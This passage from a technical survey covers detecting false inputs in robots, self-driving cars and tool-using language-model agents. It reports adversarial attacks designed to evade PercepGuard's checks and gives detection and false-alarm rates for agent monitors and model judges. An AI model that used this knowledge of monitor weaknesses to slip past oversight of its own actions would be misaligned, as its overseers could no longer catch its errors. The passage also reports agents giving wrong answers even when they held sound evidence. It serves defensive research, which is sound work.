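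For every body and detector, the share of episodes with an alarm rose abruptly from almost none to almost all as the drift got faster. The table shows the drift speeds at which this happened. The range in each row comes from different detector settings, and the last column is the drift per step multiplied by 700.

| Body | Normal prediction error | Drift per step at which detection begins | Offset after 700 steps |
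|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.163 | 0.0003–0.004 | 0.21–2.8 |
| Walker2d | 0.095 | 0.0003–0.003 | 0.21–2.1 |
| Ant | 0.025 | 0.0001–0.001 | 0.07–0.7 |
| Hopper | 0.002 | 0.007–0.012 | usually falls earlier |

Hong says that slower drift is absorbed into normal variation. These limits probably also depend on the length of the test. If a detector responds once the offset reaches 0.21, a drift of 0.0003 per step would trigger it at step 700, and a drift half as fast would take 1,400 steps. A slow drift that went undetected in this experiment might therefore be detected in a longer one.

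A more accurate model didn't make the detectors more sensitive. Enlarging the HalfCheetah network reduced its normal error from 0.254 to 0.145, but detection began at almost the same drift. Hong explains that the smoothed detector divides the error by its normal spread, which shrinks along with the error. Hopper had the most accurate model of the four robots but needed the fastest drift for detection. Sensitivity depends on how strongly the prediction error responds to drift, which a designer has to measure separately for each robot.

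The designer also has to measure false alarms separately. In Walker2d, the detectors raised an alarm in 12% to 44% of episodes with almost no drift. At a drift of 0.003 per step, no setting was meaningfully better than chance at telling drift from normal operation. CUSUM tests raised false alarms in more than 95% of drift-free episodes. Hong concludes that CUSUM tests are fundamentally unsuited to this kind of signal, because the model's errors change in size as the body moves. A larger allowance in these tests would reduce the false alarms.

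Hopper usually fell over before any detector could help. At a drift of 0.05 per step, it fell after 25 steps on average, before any detector raised an alarm. Hong estimates that the detectors needed about 50 steps of drifted data to detect it. Hopper fell in about half the episodes even with almost no drift, and in more than 99% with faster drift. For a robot like this, a 50-step delay is too long even if the detector rarely misses drift.

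Hong's most striking claim is that periodic drift is completely undetectable. In this test the offset was

$$g(t) = \varepsilon \sin\left(\frac{2\pi t}{100}\right),$$

which rises and falls once every 100 steps. Hong reports detection rates indistinguishable from zero for all four bodies, at every strength up to $\varepsilon = 0.5$. The explanation offered is that positive and negative deviations cancel over each cycle, so the prediction error contains no trace of the drift.

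The experiment doesn't establish this, partly because $\varepsilon$ means different things in the two formulas. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the steady drift grows to an offset of 7, while the periodic drift never exceeds 0.01. If the residual shifts in proportion to the offset, steady drift adds an average of $700^2\varepsilon^2/3$ to the squared error and periodic drift adds $\varepsilon^2/2$, in the same units, so steady drift adds about 330,000 times as much. Hong found that steady drift at this setting raised the power of the HalfCheetah error signal to about 200 times its normal level, while periodic drift left it roughly unchanged, as one would expect from drifts of such different sizes.

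The result also can't be due to positive and negative errors canceling out, because the detectors use the squared prediction error, which is never negative. The percentile detector also compares individual errors with the normal range instead of averaging them over a cycle.

The reported absence of alarms at the largest strength of periodic drift is hard to reconcile with Hong's other results. In HalfCheetah and Walker2d, the most sensitive settings caught steady drift that never exceeded an offset of about 0.21. A periodic drift with $\varepsilon = 0.5$ exceeds that offset about 72% of the time, in stretches of about 36 steps. If Hong used those settings in the periodic test, they should have raised alarms. The Walker2d detectors should have produced false alarms even without drift. If a detector raises false alarms in 12% of episodes, the chance that it raises none in 80 independent episodes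 is about 1 in 28,000.

Hong's results suggest that small periodic drifts can go undetected. A fair test of the stronger claim would compare periodic and steady drifts that reach the same offset. It could also include a detector for periodic errors, since the squared error should peak every 50 steps.

### Looking only for changes a fault could cause

Domberg and Schildbach missed some faults because they averaged over many variables. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *ACTUS How Uncertain Is My Action?* by working out in advance how a particular fault would change the residual. They study robots that carry out commands incorrectly, for example because a joint has slipped or an axis is badly calibrated. They keep the world model's parameters fixed.

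The method runs the model with slightly altered commands to see how its prediction would move if the robot's movements were, say, rotated or too weak. These changes form the columns of a matrix $J$, with one column for each type of fault. If $\delta$ contains the size of each fault and $e$ is the model's ordinary error, the residual is approximately

$$r = J\delta + e.$$

The check then keeps only the part of the residual that these faults could have caused. With $\Sigma$ as the covariance of the ordinary error, it computes

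$$s = J^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}r, \qquad F = J^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}J,$$

and adds up both over a series of steps to get $S$ and $\bar{F}$. The score is

$$\Lambda = \frac{S^{\top}\bar{F}^{-1}S}{\kappa},$$

where $\kappa$ is a correction, measured on sound data, for errors that vary more than the formula assumes. The operation is called a projection, and the result follows approximately a chi-squared distribution when nothing is wrong.

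Testing for a fault's known effect on the residual can catch the fault far more often than testing the total error. Suppose the model predicts 100 numbers, each with independent noise of variance 1, and a slipped joint would shift the residual by 3 units in one known direction. On sound data, the total squared error averages 100 with a standard deviation of about 14, and the slipped joint adds only 9 on average. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a test on the total catches the fault about 5% of the time. At the same rate, a test on only the part of the residual in the known direction catches it about 66% of the time, because the shift there is 3 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

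Total error can fall when a fault occurs. If the model's prediction is already wrong by −3 in that direction, the slipped joint cancels the error and reduces the total by 9. The projected score still rises if the designer has measured the model's usual bias on sound data and subtracted it. Li and colleagues give another case, in which a weak motor makes the robot move less than commanded. The total error can then drop because the model tends to make smaller errors when predicting smaller movements.

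They tested 254 faults in three simulated tasks and measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty sequence scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Using total error as the score gave an AUROC of only 0.44 to 0.60 for the weakest faults. The projected score beat the best alternative by 0.04 to 0.21, except in tests where the faults were so large that every method caught them. Measurements on sound data alone predicted each of its AUROCs to within 0.04.

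On a real robot arm, the researchers introduced a 10-degree error in the base joint that the joint sensors couldn't detect. A camera on the wrist provided a second source of information, and the world model used its images to estimate a rotation of 10.1 degrees.

The method requires a list of possible faults. Li and colleagues cover distorted commands but not false sensor readings. The same calculation should work for a sensor fault if the designer can work out how it would change the residual, much as each column of $W$ did for the three sources earlier. Li and colleagues propose using the rest of the residual to flag faults that aren't on the list, but small changes could again be hidden in a large total. If a fault is smaller than the model's normal variation between recording sessions, more data from the same session won't reveal it unless the designer also has uncorrupted data from that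 session for comparison.

### Checking what an object is against how it moves

Predicting future camera images is much harder on a public road than in a laboratory. A self-driving car can instead check whether its conclusions about the images agree with one another. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) describes a check of this kind called PercepGuard. The car's vision software gives each object a label, such as "car" or "person", and a track, a series of boxes showing where the object was in successive frames. PercepGuard uses a neural network to guess the label from the track alone and raises an alarm if its guess differs from the software's label.

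Suppose an attacker mounts a screen on the back of a car and displays a pattern that makes the software label the car as a person. The software might then brake hard on a motorway. But the boxes around the object are still as wide as a car and move like one, so PercepGuard labels it a car and raises an alarm. This takes about five frames, or 0.17 seconds at 30 frames per second.

PercepGuard wrongly flagged 5% of genuine objects in recorded street traffic. If these errors were independent, checking 20 genuine objects would produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time.

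Man and colleagues also tested the check against attackers who know about it and try to change the boxes' shape and position as well as the label. They made the check harder to fool by adding the car's speed and its speed relative to the object. An object that stays directly ahead while the car drives at 40 miles per hour is unlikely to be a pedestrian. The table shows the share of successful mislabellings that PercepGuard detected. The results without speed data come from recorded traffic and those with speed data from a simulator, so the columns aren't strictly comparable.

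| What the attacker does | Without speed data | With speed data |
|---|---|---|
| Displays a pattern, unaware of the check | 100% | not tested |
| Displays a pattern designed to pass the check | 86% | 99% |
| Alters more than half the image, designed to pass the check | 42% | 97% |
| Also falsifies the car's own speed | not applicable | 85% |
| Also falsifies the car's own speed and the relative speed | not applicable | 73% |

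The displayed patterns in the table cover a square of 60 × 60 pixels, about 2% of the image. The speed data helped because it came from other sensors, and much of the benefit disappeared when the attacker could falsify their readings too. The speed data didn't noticeably reduce false alarms.

In road tests with a screen or projector, PercepGuard caught 43 of 45 attacks. Both misses occurred at 2 miles per hour, a plausible speed for both a car and a pedestrian. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), which proposes a competing defence, tested PercepGuard on 147 attacked tracks and reported an F1 score of 0.781 out of 1, which reflects both missed attacks and false alarms. PercepGuard's detection rate also depends heavily on the type of attack. A physical attack on cameras that follow a moving target, described in *FlyTrap* (2025), triggered the check in only 2.8% of cases, less than its usual false-alarm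 rate.

Some of the same researchers then built a check that also examines the parts of each object. Muller, Man and colleagues report in *VOGUES* that it detected 96.78% of attacks on average, with a false-alarm rate of 3.29%. Other recent checks compare different sources of visual information. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares the boxes from one vision model with the object outlines from another, though a false image can mislead both models in the same way if they share a camera. *AD$^2$* (2026) trains a classifier to look for inconsistencies between overlapping cameras and between successive moments.

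### When the learned model is wrong

These checks treat a mismatch between prediction and observation as evidence of a bad input, so they can flag a correct input when the learned model predicts badly. In one of Domberg and Schildbach's simulations, a push sent a spacecraft to the edge of the screen. The camera image was correct, but the world model predicted that the craft would disappear because it had rarely been there during training. Ward and colleagues also warn that a harmless change in background colour could trigger their monitor.

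A model can also be wrong about situations that look familiar. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) studies agents that use a world model to plan. The planner generates 300 random sequences of actions, keeps the 30 with the best predicted results, generates new sequences similar to those, and repeats this for 30 rounds. In a task called Wall, where an agent has to go through a door between two rooms, the plans worked in 56% of problems after 11 rounds but in only 39% after 30, even though the predicted results kept improving.

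The planner selects some plans because the model overestimates how good they are, and a longer search can find more of these plans. In 52% of the problems where the planner found a working plan, it had replaced that plan with a failing one by the end of the search.

The model's predictions were almost no help in detecting these failures. Tian and colleagues tried to distinguish working plans from failing ones by their predicted results and obtained an AUROC of 0.51. Measuring how closely the predicted final state resembled the training data gave 0.47. The planner had chosen plans whose predicted outcomes looked successful, so the failing plans looked as normal as the rest.

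When an agent's plan fails because its learned model is wrong, a plausibility check that uses the same model can flag a correct observation. For example, the model may predict that the agent has reached its goal, while the camera correctly shows it on the wrong side of a wall. The residual, or difference between the prediction and the observation, is then large, so the check would flag the camera image.

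In the Wall task, the cause was an error in the training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both relationships, yet its error on validation data looked normal. Retraining it with corrected positions reduced the share of lost solutions from 52% to 5%. A designer who tests a model only on data from the same source as its training data can therefore miss a systematic error and set a threshold that treats it as normal.

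Tian and colleagues also tested the model's predictions without correcting the data. A second, smaller network takes two successive predicted states and estimates the total action that would lead from one to the other. If this differs from the planned action, the prediction is inconsistent, and the planner gives the plan a worse score. This reduced the share of lost solutions in the Wall task to 10% and raised the success rate from 39% to 76%. However, for planners that rarely lost solutions in the first place, the check brought no significant improvement and sometimes lowered the success rate, in one object-pushing task from 67% to 52%. The researchers therefore recommend first running the planner on about 50 problems, carrying out its plan after every round of the search, and counting how many solutions it finds and then loses.

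## Checking the tool outputs of language-model agents

People have usually written down how business records relate to one another. An invoice's total equals the sum of its lines, for example, and a parcel can't arrive before it ships. This gives a language-model agent that works with such records an advantage over a robot with a camera, because a designer can turn these relations directly into checks without training a network to predict the next input. But the agent also reads product descriptions, articles and other free text, which follow few such rules.

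### What serves as the world model

The simplest model is the tool's own description of what it returns. Most tools have a schema, which lists the fields in a reply and the type of each, such as a date or a number. The designer can add ranges, such as a price above zero, and lists of allowed values, such as the possible statuses of an order. The reply should also match the request, so an agent that asks about order 1042 should not receive order 1024.

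Arithmetic gives stronger checks because it links several values. A program can add up an invoice again, repeat a currency conversion, or divide a sum by a count to check an average. It can also check that separate records agree. In an online shop, for example, the amount a customer paid should equal the total price of the items, unless the customer cancelled the order.

If the agent has just changed something, the expected effect of that change serves as the model for checking the output. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) gives each action its own test, which reads the new state without altering it and returns true, false or unknown. "Unknown" is necessary because some systems take time to update. If a new order hasn't changed the order total a second later, the order may have failed, or the total may be out of date. If the test could return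 only true or false, it might return false for an order that succeeded, and the agent might then place the order twice.

The agent can also ask a second source, which adds information only if it doesn't draw on the same records as the first.

Writing all these rules by hand takes time, so Panthi and Abdelfattah (*Outcome Monitors*, 2026) used a program to find them in recordings of sound runs. The program accepts a rule if there were enough recorded cases and the rule held in all of them.

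| Kind of rule | Example | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Echo | The reply repeats the order number in the request | 2 requests with their replies |
| Positive number | A price is above zero | 3 values |
| Allowed categories | An order's status is one of a few words | 4 values, at most 8 of them different |
| Linear relation | Tax is 20% of the price | 4 replies with 3 different values |
| Date order | A booking starts before it ends | 2 replies |

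The program produced 15,041 rules from 400 recorded runs in under two seconds. Panthi and Abdelfattah tested them on ToolMaze, a benchmark that makes simulated tools fail. The rules flagged 79.6% of the faulty tool outputs and 1.39% of the sound ones. An earlier check that used only the schema flagged 55% of the faulty outputs and 18% of the sound ones.

That test may overstate how well the rules work, because the benchmark's faults resemble the violations the rules describe. Panthi and Abdelfattah therefore added faults based on a published list of real incidents. The list's author had not seen the kinds of rules being tested. Detection fell to about 46%. With one of the two models in this test, the rules caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values but only 6 of 27 in plausible text.

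A rule learned from only two or four examples may also reflect a coincidence. In a separate test, the rules raised 16 false alarms across 14 of 114 sound runs. One response is to act less strictly when an output fails a learned rule. Guard, the system in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), withholds a tool output that fails an exact check but only adds a warning to one that fails a learned check.

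### The best-selling store, check by check

The question about the best-selling store shows how much these checks differ. Suppose the sales table gives Store A \$380,000, Store B \$450,000 and Store C \$290,000, with a grand total of \$1,120,000. The agent asks a tool for each store's revenue and then names the store with the highest. The table below lists five things that could go wrong. The independent source is the bank's record of payments to each store.

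| What goes wrong | Types and ranges | Balance with the grand total | Recomputing from the rows | Independent source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store B's amount arrives as −\$450,000 | caught | caught | caught | caught |
| Store B's amount arrives as \$540,000 | missed | caught | caught | caught |
| The names of Stores A and B change places | missed | missed | caught | caught |
| The sales table credits \$50,000 of Store B's sales to Store A | missed | missed | missed | caught |
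| An outdated description sends the agent to a column that omits online sales | missed | missed | missed | caught |

A range check rejects a negative revenue but accepts an incorrect figure of \$540,000, which is a reasonable amount for a successful store. Checking the balance catches the error because the three stores' revenues now add up to \$1,210,000, which is \$90,000 too much.

The balance check doesn't detect that the names of Stores A and B were swapped. Store A is now listed at \$450,000 and Store B at \$380,000, but the total across all stores is still \$1,120,000. Adding up Store A's own rows reveals the swap, because they come to \$380,000, leaving a residual of \$70,000.

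Recomputing can't catch errors in the rows. With \$50,000 in the wrong place, the table shows \$430,000 for Store A and \$400,000 for Store B, so every calculation from it shows that Store A sold more. The outdated description causes a similar problem because the grand total and the recomputed sums all come from the same wrong column. Only a comparison with the bank's figures can reveal that error, and the comparison needs a threshold because some payments arrive days after the sale.

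The agent only reads data in this task, so the expected effect of its last action doesn't matter. It would matter if the agent had just entered a refund for Store B.

### How often agents notice false outputs themselves

Written checks would matter less if agents reliably noticed false outputs on their own. Kraishan (2026) measured how often they do in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, using 24 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, whose simulated environments include a file system, a trading account and a travel-booking service. In each faulty run, software between the agent and its tools introduced a single fault. It reported a timeout, removed a tool, rejected a parameter name, or silently corrupted a result. A silent corruption kept the reply's normal format but might change a number by 20% to 60%, drop an item from a list or replace a field.

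Kraishan ran 1,920 trials with six models: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the reasoning and standard versions of Qwen3. All of them are weaker than the leading models of December 2026. For each trial, another language model read one tool result and the agent's next message, then judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. The judging model wasn't told whether there was a fault. It agreed with a human reader in 86% of a sample of cases.

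| Tool result | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | 936 | 91.3% |
| Silent corruption | 374 | 58.8% |
| Sound result | 306 | 26.8% |

As a plausibility check, these agents had a detection rate of 58.8% and a false-alarm rate of 26.8% per result. If 1 result in 100 were corrupt, only about 2% of their alarms would be correct. The detection rate also includes reactions that would have occurred without the corruption. If 26.8% of the corrupted results would have drawn a reaction anyway, the corruption caused a reaction in only about 44% of the rest.

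Agents detected the three explicit errors at almost the same rate, between 91% and 92%, although each error required a different response. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message and pay less attention to the content of a result. Models that reasoned at length noticed faults less often than their sibling models (by 9.3 percentage points) and changed their next action more often (by 10.4 points), with no clear difference in how many tasks they recovered.

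Kraishan then added a line to the instructions for the two Claude models, asking them to check briefly after every tool call whether the result was what they expected. Their detection rate for silent corruption was 60.6% without the line and 59.6% with it. The test covered only one instruction and one family of models. Kraishan contrasts the result with earlier work by Sun and colleagues, in which a short disclaimer improved detection. In that work, the model was asked to judge a single output and didn't have to carry out a longer task at the same time.

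Agents are hard to compare in this kind of experiment because each takes its own route through a task. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that one agent may later come across evidence that contradicts the false output, while another never does. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, reduced this difference by giving every model the same recorded start to a task. At a chosen point, the record contained a correct value, a plausible wrong value or an explicit error. They built 167 sets of these records from nine workflows in use at an e-commerce business and tested ten models, including some newer than Kraishan's.

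| Model | Success with the correct value | With an explicit error | With a silent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.5% | 50.7% | 40.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 52.6% | 36.3% |

These two did best of the ten models on silent errors but still lost about half of their successes. Across all ten, agents noticed a silent error in 21% to 34% of runs. That is lower than Kraishan's figure, partly because Zhang and colleagues counted an error as noticed only if the agent also acted on it.

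Wrong categories did more damage than wrong numbers. When a category was too broad or too narrow, agents noticed the error in 10% of runs and completed 14% of the tasks. When a number had moved into a neighbouring range, they noticed it in 34% of runs and completed 22% of the tasks. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a viewer who mainly watches local football. One of the videos mentions blockchain-based fan tokens, and the profile tool returns "blockchain" as the viewer's interest. Because "blockchain" is a valid interest, only the viewer's history can show that it is wrong.

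Some silent errors are harmless. If the rule is to act when the average viewing time exceeds 60 seconds, tool outputs of 64 and 77 lead to the same action. But a model that compared the consequences classified 87% of the false values in the study as changing the result for the business.

### What a second look adds

An agent that suspects an error still has to find the right answer. Tao and Yin studied this step with ToxicBench, which includes the question about the stores. In the benchmark, software between the agent and its tools changes what a tool returns but not the underlying tables, so the correct answer is still available.

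GPT-5.4-mini attempted 118 tasks in three agent frameworks. With sound tool outputs, it solved 92% to 99% of the tasks. With corrupted outputs, its success rate fell by 26 to 39 percentage points, to between 59% and 67%. These figures understate the effect of a false output, because in 14% to 26% of the runs meant to include corruption, the agent never made a tool call that could be corrupted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6-35B, tested on smaller sets of tasks, also did worse with corrupted outputs in nearly every combination of model and framework.

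Tao and Yin then tried several remedies with Claude Haiku 4.5. One was to run the task twice, without telling the second run about the first, and keep the second answer. Another was to give the second run the first answer and ask it to verify that answer against the data. A third added a checklist that included units, filters and whether each amount belonged to the right name.

| Method | Success with corrupted outputs | Average time |
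|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% | 17 seconds |
| Plain second attempt | 100% | 36 seconds |
| Second run verifies the first answer | 90% | 34 seconds |
| Verification with a checklist | 97% | 40 seconds |

The automatic scoring may explain the gap between the second attempt and verification. When people scored 20 of the tasks, both methods solved all 20, while a single attempt solved 16. Either way, the instruction to verify had no measurable advantage over trying again.

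Retrying worked well because the software corrupted only one output per task, so the second run usually received correct outputs. This kind of corruption resembles a brief glitch, whereas a bug in a tool would produce the same false result on the second attempt.

Tao and Yin wrote 24 questions about three public tables of penguins, cars and bicycle rentals to separate the effect of evidence from that of instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 first received a false result for each question and accepted it every time. It then either started afresh or reviewed its earlier work, and either way received a new result for the same calculation. Each question had two trials per condition.

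| Second result | Correct after starting afresh | Correct after a review |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 48 of 48 | 47 of 48 |
| Corrupted in the same way | 0 of 48 | 0 of 48 |

The only run that failed with sound evidence reached its limit on model requests while paging through raw data. Neither approach helped when the evidence was corrupted.

Yet the agents could have found the correct answer, because the software altered only the calculation that the question asked for and left the raw rows and other calculations untouched. Suppose the tool gives an average of 250 for 300 records whose sum is 60,000. The true average is 200, and one division would reveal the error. None of the 96 runs with corrupted evidence made a successful query of this kind. A written check can do such a calculation every time, without relying on the agent to think of it.

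The experiment also shows that redundancy within a single reply can help. The tool returned each result as a number and as two pieces of text. When the software altered only the number, the agent's first answer was correct for 20 of the 24 questions. The agent may have noticed the mismatch or just copied one of the correct versions. When all three versions were wrong, every first answer was wrong.

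Tao and Yin corrupted outputs repeatedly in a further 1,572 runs. In 101 runs, the agent checked a false result and still gave the false answer. In 78 of those, every relevant check had also returned corrupted evidence. None of ToxicBench's tasks offers a truly independent source, so the results don't show how agents would use one.

An agent can also obtain good evidence and still give a bad answer. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, agents could always recover reliable evidence by calling the tool again. Agents that noticed a problem and did so completed 66% of their tasks, compared with 39% for those that noticed but didn't. Some agents obtained the right information but then merged it with something else or replaced it with their own guess.

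Zhang and colleagues also tested a stronger version of the instruction to check. Before using any tool result, the model had to take an extra step to consider whether the result was trustworthy. All three models in this test noticed more errors and called the tool again more often, but success rates rose only modestly for two of them and not at all for Claude Opus 4.8.

### Recomputation, shape checks and statistical monitors

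*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compared written checks with a statistical monitor. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and on small versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 (3 to 8 billion parameters). These models are far behind the leading models of December 2026 and probably make more mistakes.

In the main comparison, a Qwen2.5 agent looked up figures with its tools and reported a total. One check recomputed the total from the tool outputs the agent received. A coverage check confirmed that the agent had made every call the task required. The statistical monitor learned from sound runs how an agent's text, uncertainty and actions normally change from step to step. It used a CUSUM to add up deviations from that pattern.

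| Method | Failed runs caught | Sound runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputing the total | 60% | 0 of 63 |
| Recomputing, plus the coverage check | 96% | 0 of 63 |
| Statistical monitor | 54% | 11 of 63 |

Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in these runs, which made the test easier. On 120 new runs with the checks unchanged, recomputing caught 54% of failures, or 93% with the coverage check, and raised no false alarms in 64 sound runs. Zero false alarms in 127 sound runs is a good result, but the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.3% per run, at 95% confidence.

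Most of the failures in this comparison were the agent's own mistakes, such as adding figures incorrectly or skipping a call. Recomputing the total would not catch a false tool output. If a tool returns \$540 instead of \$450 and the agent adds it correctly, the recomputed total will contain the same error. Dubey notes that catching a wrong but well-formed number requires an external reference.

Another of Dubey's checks does examine the tool outputs. It compares the shape of each output with the forms the tool is known to return, so it can catch a truncated record or garbled text. It caught 46% of the runs in which Dubey had deliberately corrupted the tool outputs and flagged none of 1,825 sound runs. In 215 of the 218 runs it flagged, it raised the alarm within one step of the start of the fault. This check would miss the false reply about Store A, because a swapped label has the right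 shape.

The statistical monitor was much harder to reuse. Dubey calibrated it on Qwen2.5 and then applied it to Llama 3.1 doing the same tasks with the same tools. It flagged 75% of sound runs, with an AUROC of 0.53, close to guessing. After recalibration on sound Llama runs, the AUROC rose to 0.885. On runs from another project's agents, the monitor ranked failed runs above sound ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.745. But at a threshold meant to flag 5% of sound runs, it caught only 4.8% of the failures.

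The written checks needed no recalibration, because a total must equal the sum of its parts no matter which model calculated it. They caught all 110 failed runs of Llama 3.1 and flagged none of its 10 sound ones.

Dubey also used the alarms to try to repair 55 runs that the checks had correctly flagged as wrong. Dubey returned each run to the agent's last fact-gathering step and let it continue from there with different amounts of help.

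| What the agent received | Runs repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing, only a fresh attempt from that step | 16% |
| The name of the failed check | 45% |
| A general instruction to check again | 36% |
| The details of the error, often including the correct total | 36% |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% |

Naming the failed check was the only kind of help whose results differed clearly from those of a fresh attempt, after correcting for the number of kinds tested. With this help, overall success rose from 52% to 73% across 120 runs. No correct run became wrong, because the checks had flagged none of them. However, the repairs depended on sound tool outputs. In separate tests with broken tools, trying again returned the same faulty result.

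### Written checks compared with a model's judgement

Many developers ask a second language model, known as a judge, whether each step looks right. The judge can assess the meaning of a text, which equations can't do. Each check requires an extra model call, and the judge also makes mistakes.

Dubey tested one such judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 161 cases. It caught 55% of failures and flagged 5.2% of sound cases. It caught all 21 cases in which an agent had drifted from its goal, but only 18% of those with corrupted tool outputs. The statistical monitor, calibrated for the same agents, caught all the corrupted cases. A judge and a cheaper statistical monitor can therefore be useful together even when neither is good alone.

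A judge's accuracy depends heavily on the information it has. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) intercepted an agent's first tool call and changed one detail, for instance replacing London with Manchester in a weather request, so that the agent received a correct result for the wrong city. Gurram compared 1,085 of these runs with unaltered runs of the same tasks by the same models. The seven models included GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek-V3, all of them old by December 2026.

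The change raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%, or 22 percentage points, when a program checked the runs against the correct calls and values. When a panel of three model judges scored the same runs, the increase was only 2.5 points. The judges had the agent's answer and a reference text that described the task without giving the right answer, so they could not tell whether a temperature belonged to London or Manchester.

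This comparison is somewhat unfair to judges in general, because a judge that could read the tool calls and outputs might have done much better. The program could also rerun the simulated tools to get the correct result, which a check in normal use can't do. If the weather tool's reply names the city, checking that it matches the city the agent asked for would be enough to catch this fault.

The wording of a judge's instructions also affects its verdicts. Gurram tested 17 combinations of judge and prompt on answers that people had already labelled. The combinations' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.21 to 0.72, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A designer who changes the prompt or the model therefore has to measure the judge's error rates again.

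Written rules can also perform poorly. Gurram tested a monitor that stopped the agent after two tool errors, or when its answer contained a number that appeared in no tool output. With GPT-4o-mini, the monitor stopped 186 tasks that Gurram could score exactly. The agent answered 100 of those tasks wrongly in a comparison run without the monitor, whereas stopping 186 tasks at random would have caught about 130 wrong answers. The monitor did worse than random partly because the rule about numbers flagged list numbering and parts of dates as unsupported figures.

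Panthi and Abdelfattah compared warnings from their mined rules with a reviewer model, using two DeepSeek V4 models on 80 tasks. The warnings raised the share of completed tasks by 15 percentage points and added 7% to the cost. The reviewer raised the share by 3.75 points, which could be chance, and added 498% to the cost. But the reviewer examined each tool call before it ran, so it couldn't check the result for faults. The warnings also listed other tools that the agent could use, and later tests found that the improvement came from that list. The experiment is therefore better evidence about cost than about which method detects more faults.

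Overall, the evidence favours a written check wherever an exact relation exists. Such a check gives the same result every time, takes very little compute and can be correct by definition, as when it tests whether a total equals the sum of its parts. A model judge is more useful for questions of meaning, such as whether a document is relevant to the task. *AgentCheck* (2026), a workbench for testing agents, uses deterministic checks to test how the agent handled a fault and a model judge to help diagnose what happened.

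### When no explicit model exists

For some inputs, nobody can specify the correct value, so a program can't calculate a residual. If an agent looks up whether a film is good, a program can confirm that a particular critic wrote the review and that the agent quoted it accurately, but it can't calculate how far the critic's opinion is from the correct one.

An agent can check some claims in news articles. If an article says that a company's profit doubled from \$40 million to \$90 million, the arithmetic is wrong. The agent can also compare a quoted court ruling with the ruling itself, or notice that an article describes an event dated after the article was published. But if an article says that a minister has decided to resign, no equation can predict that decision, so the agent has to rely on other reports and on how trustworthy their sources are.

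Agents are easily misled by plausible but wrong tool outputs. When Tao and Yin supplied evidence that looked relevant but supported a wrong conclusion, agents solved 69% of the tasks on average. *The Synthetic Web* (2026) tested agents on a simulated internet and placed a single plausible but false page at the top of their search results. This greatly reduced the agents' performance, even though they could also reach correct evidence.

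Finding other pages that agree is little help if they all copied the same press release.

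## What the agent should do after an alarm

After an alarm, the agent has to choose a response, often before anyone knows what went wrong. Researchers have studied this choice much less than detection. Lu, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 30 papers from 2014 to 2023 related to returning a machine under attack to a safe condition, and remarked that this was a small number for a survey (*Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems*, 2024).

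The table lists the main responses available to robots and software agents.

| Response | When it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ask again | The error may be a brief glitch | A lasting fault returns the same false result |
| Consult another source | An independent source exists and there is time to use it | It may rely on the same corrupted record |
| Drop the suspect input | The agent knows which input is wrong and can work without it | A wrong diagnosis removes a good input |
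| Act on the prediction | The gap will be short and the model is accurate | The error grows with every step |
| Take a safe default action | The action doesn't depend on the suspect input | The default may be expensive, or unsafe in that place |
| Undo earlier actions | The agent has already acted on the input, and the effects are reversible | The agent may not go back far enough |
| Hand over to a person | A mistake would be expensive and the decision can wait | People are slow, and too many alarms overwhelm them |

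An agent can combine several of these responses. If the sales figure in the reordering example looks wrong, the agent can hold the order while it queries the database again and compares the result with the payment records.

When an agent undoes its actions after an alarm, it has to include those it took between the start of the fault and its detection. If a check takes ten steps to detect a fault, every action in those ten steps is suspect. Returning a language-model agent to an earlier step also helps only if its tools then give correct results.

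The safe default depends on the situation. A car can park on the shoulder, but Dash, Karimibiuki and colleagues (2022) warn in *Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* that a drone that lands after every alarm may land in a dangerous place or where the attacker can seize it. Some machines have a simple, verified backup controller that keeps them stable while the main one restarts. Lu and colleagues note that this design assumes the sensors still work, so it protects against a corrupted controller but not against false inputs.

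### Dropping only what is wrong

Lu and colleagues distinguish between ignoring a suspect sensor (hard exclusion) and reducing its weight (soft exclusion). Suppose a car has a speed sensor on each of its four wheels. On a straight road, three read 20 metres per second and the fourth reads 30, so the average is 22.5. Ignoring the fourth sensor lowers the average to 20, while giving it a quarter of its normal weight lowers the average to about 20.8.

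Soft exclusion loses less information if the alarm was false. But if the fourth sensor read 100, that reading would still raise the average to about 26 at the same reduced weight, so soft exclusion is better for small, doubtful mismatches than for large ones.

Dropping too many inputs can also do harm. Dash and colleagues tested an existing recovery method that responds to any alarm by ignoring all sensors and steering by predictions. When they falsified two of a drone's five types of sensor during take-off, the drone climbed to 18 metres instead of 10. After a second attack during landing, it touched down 15 metres from its target.

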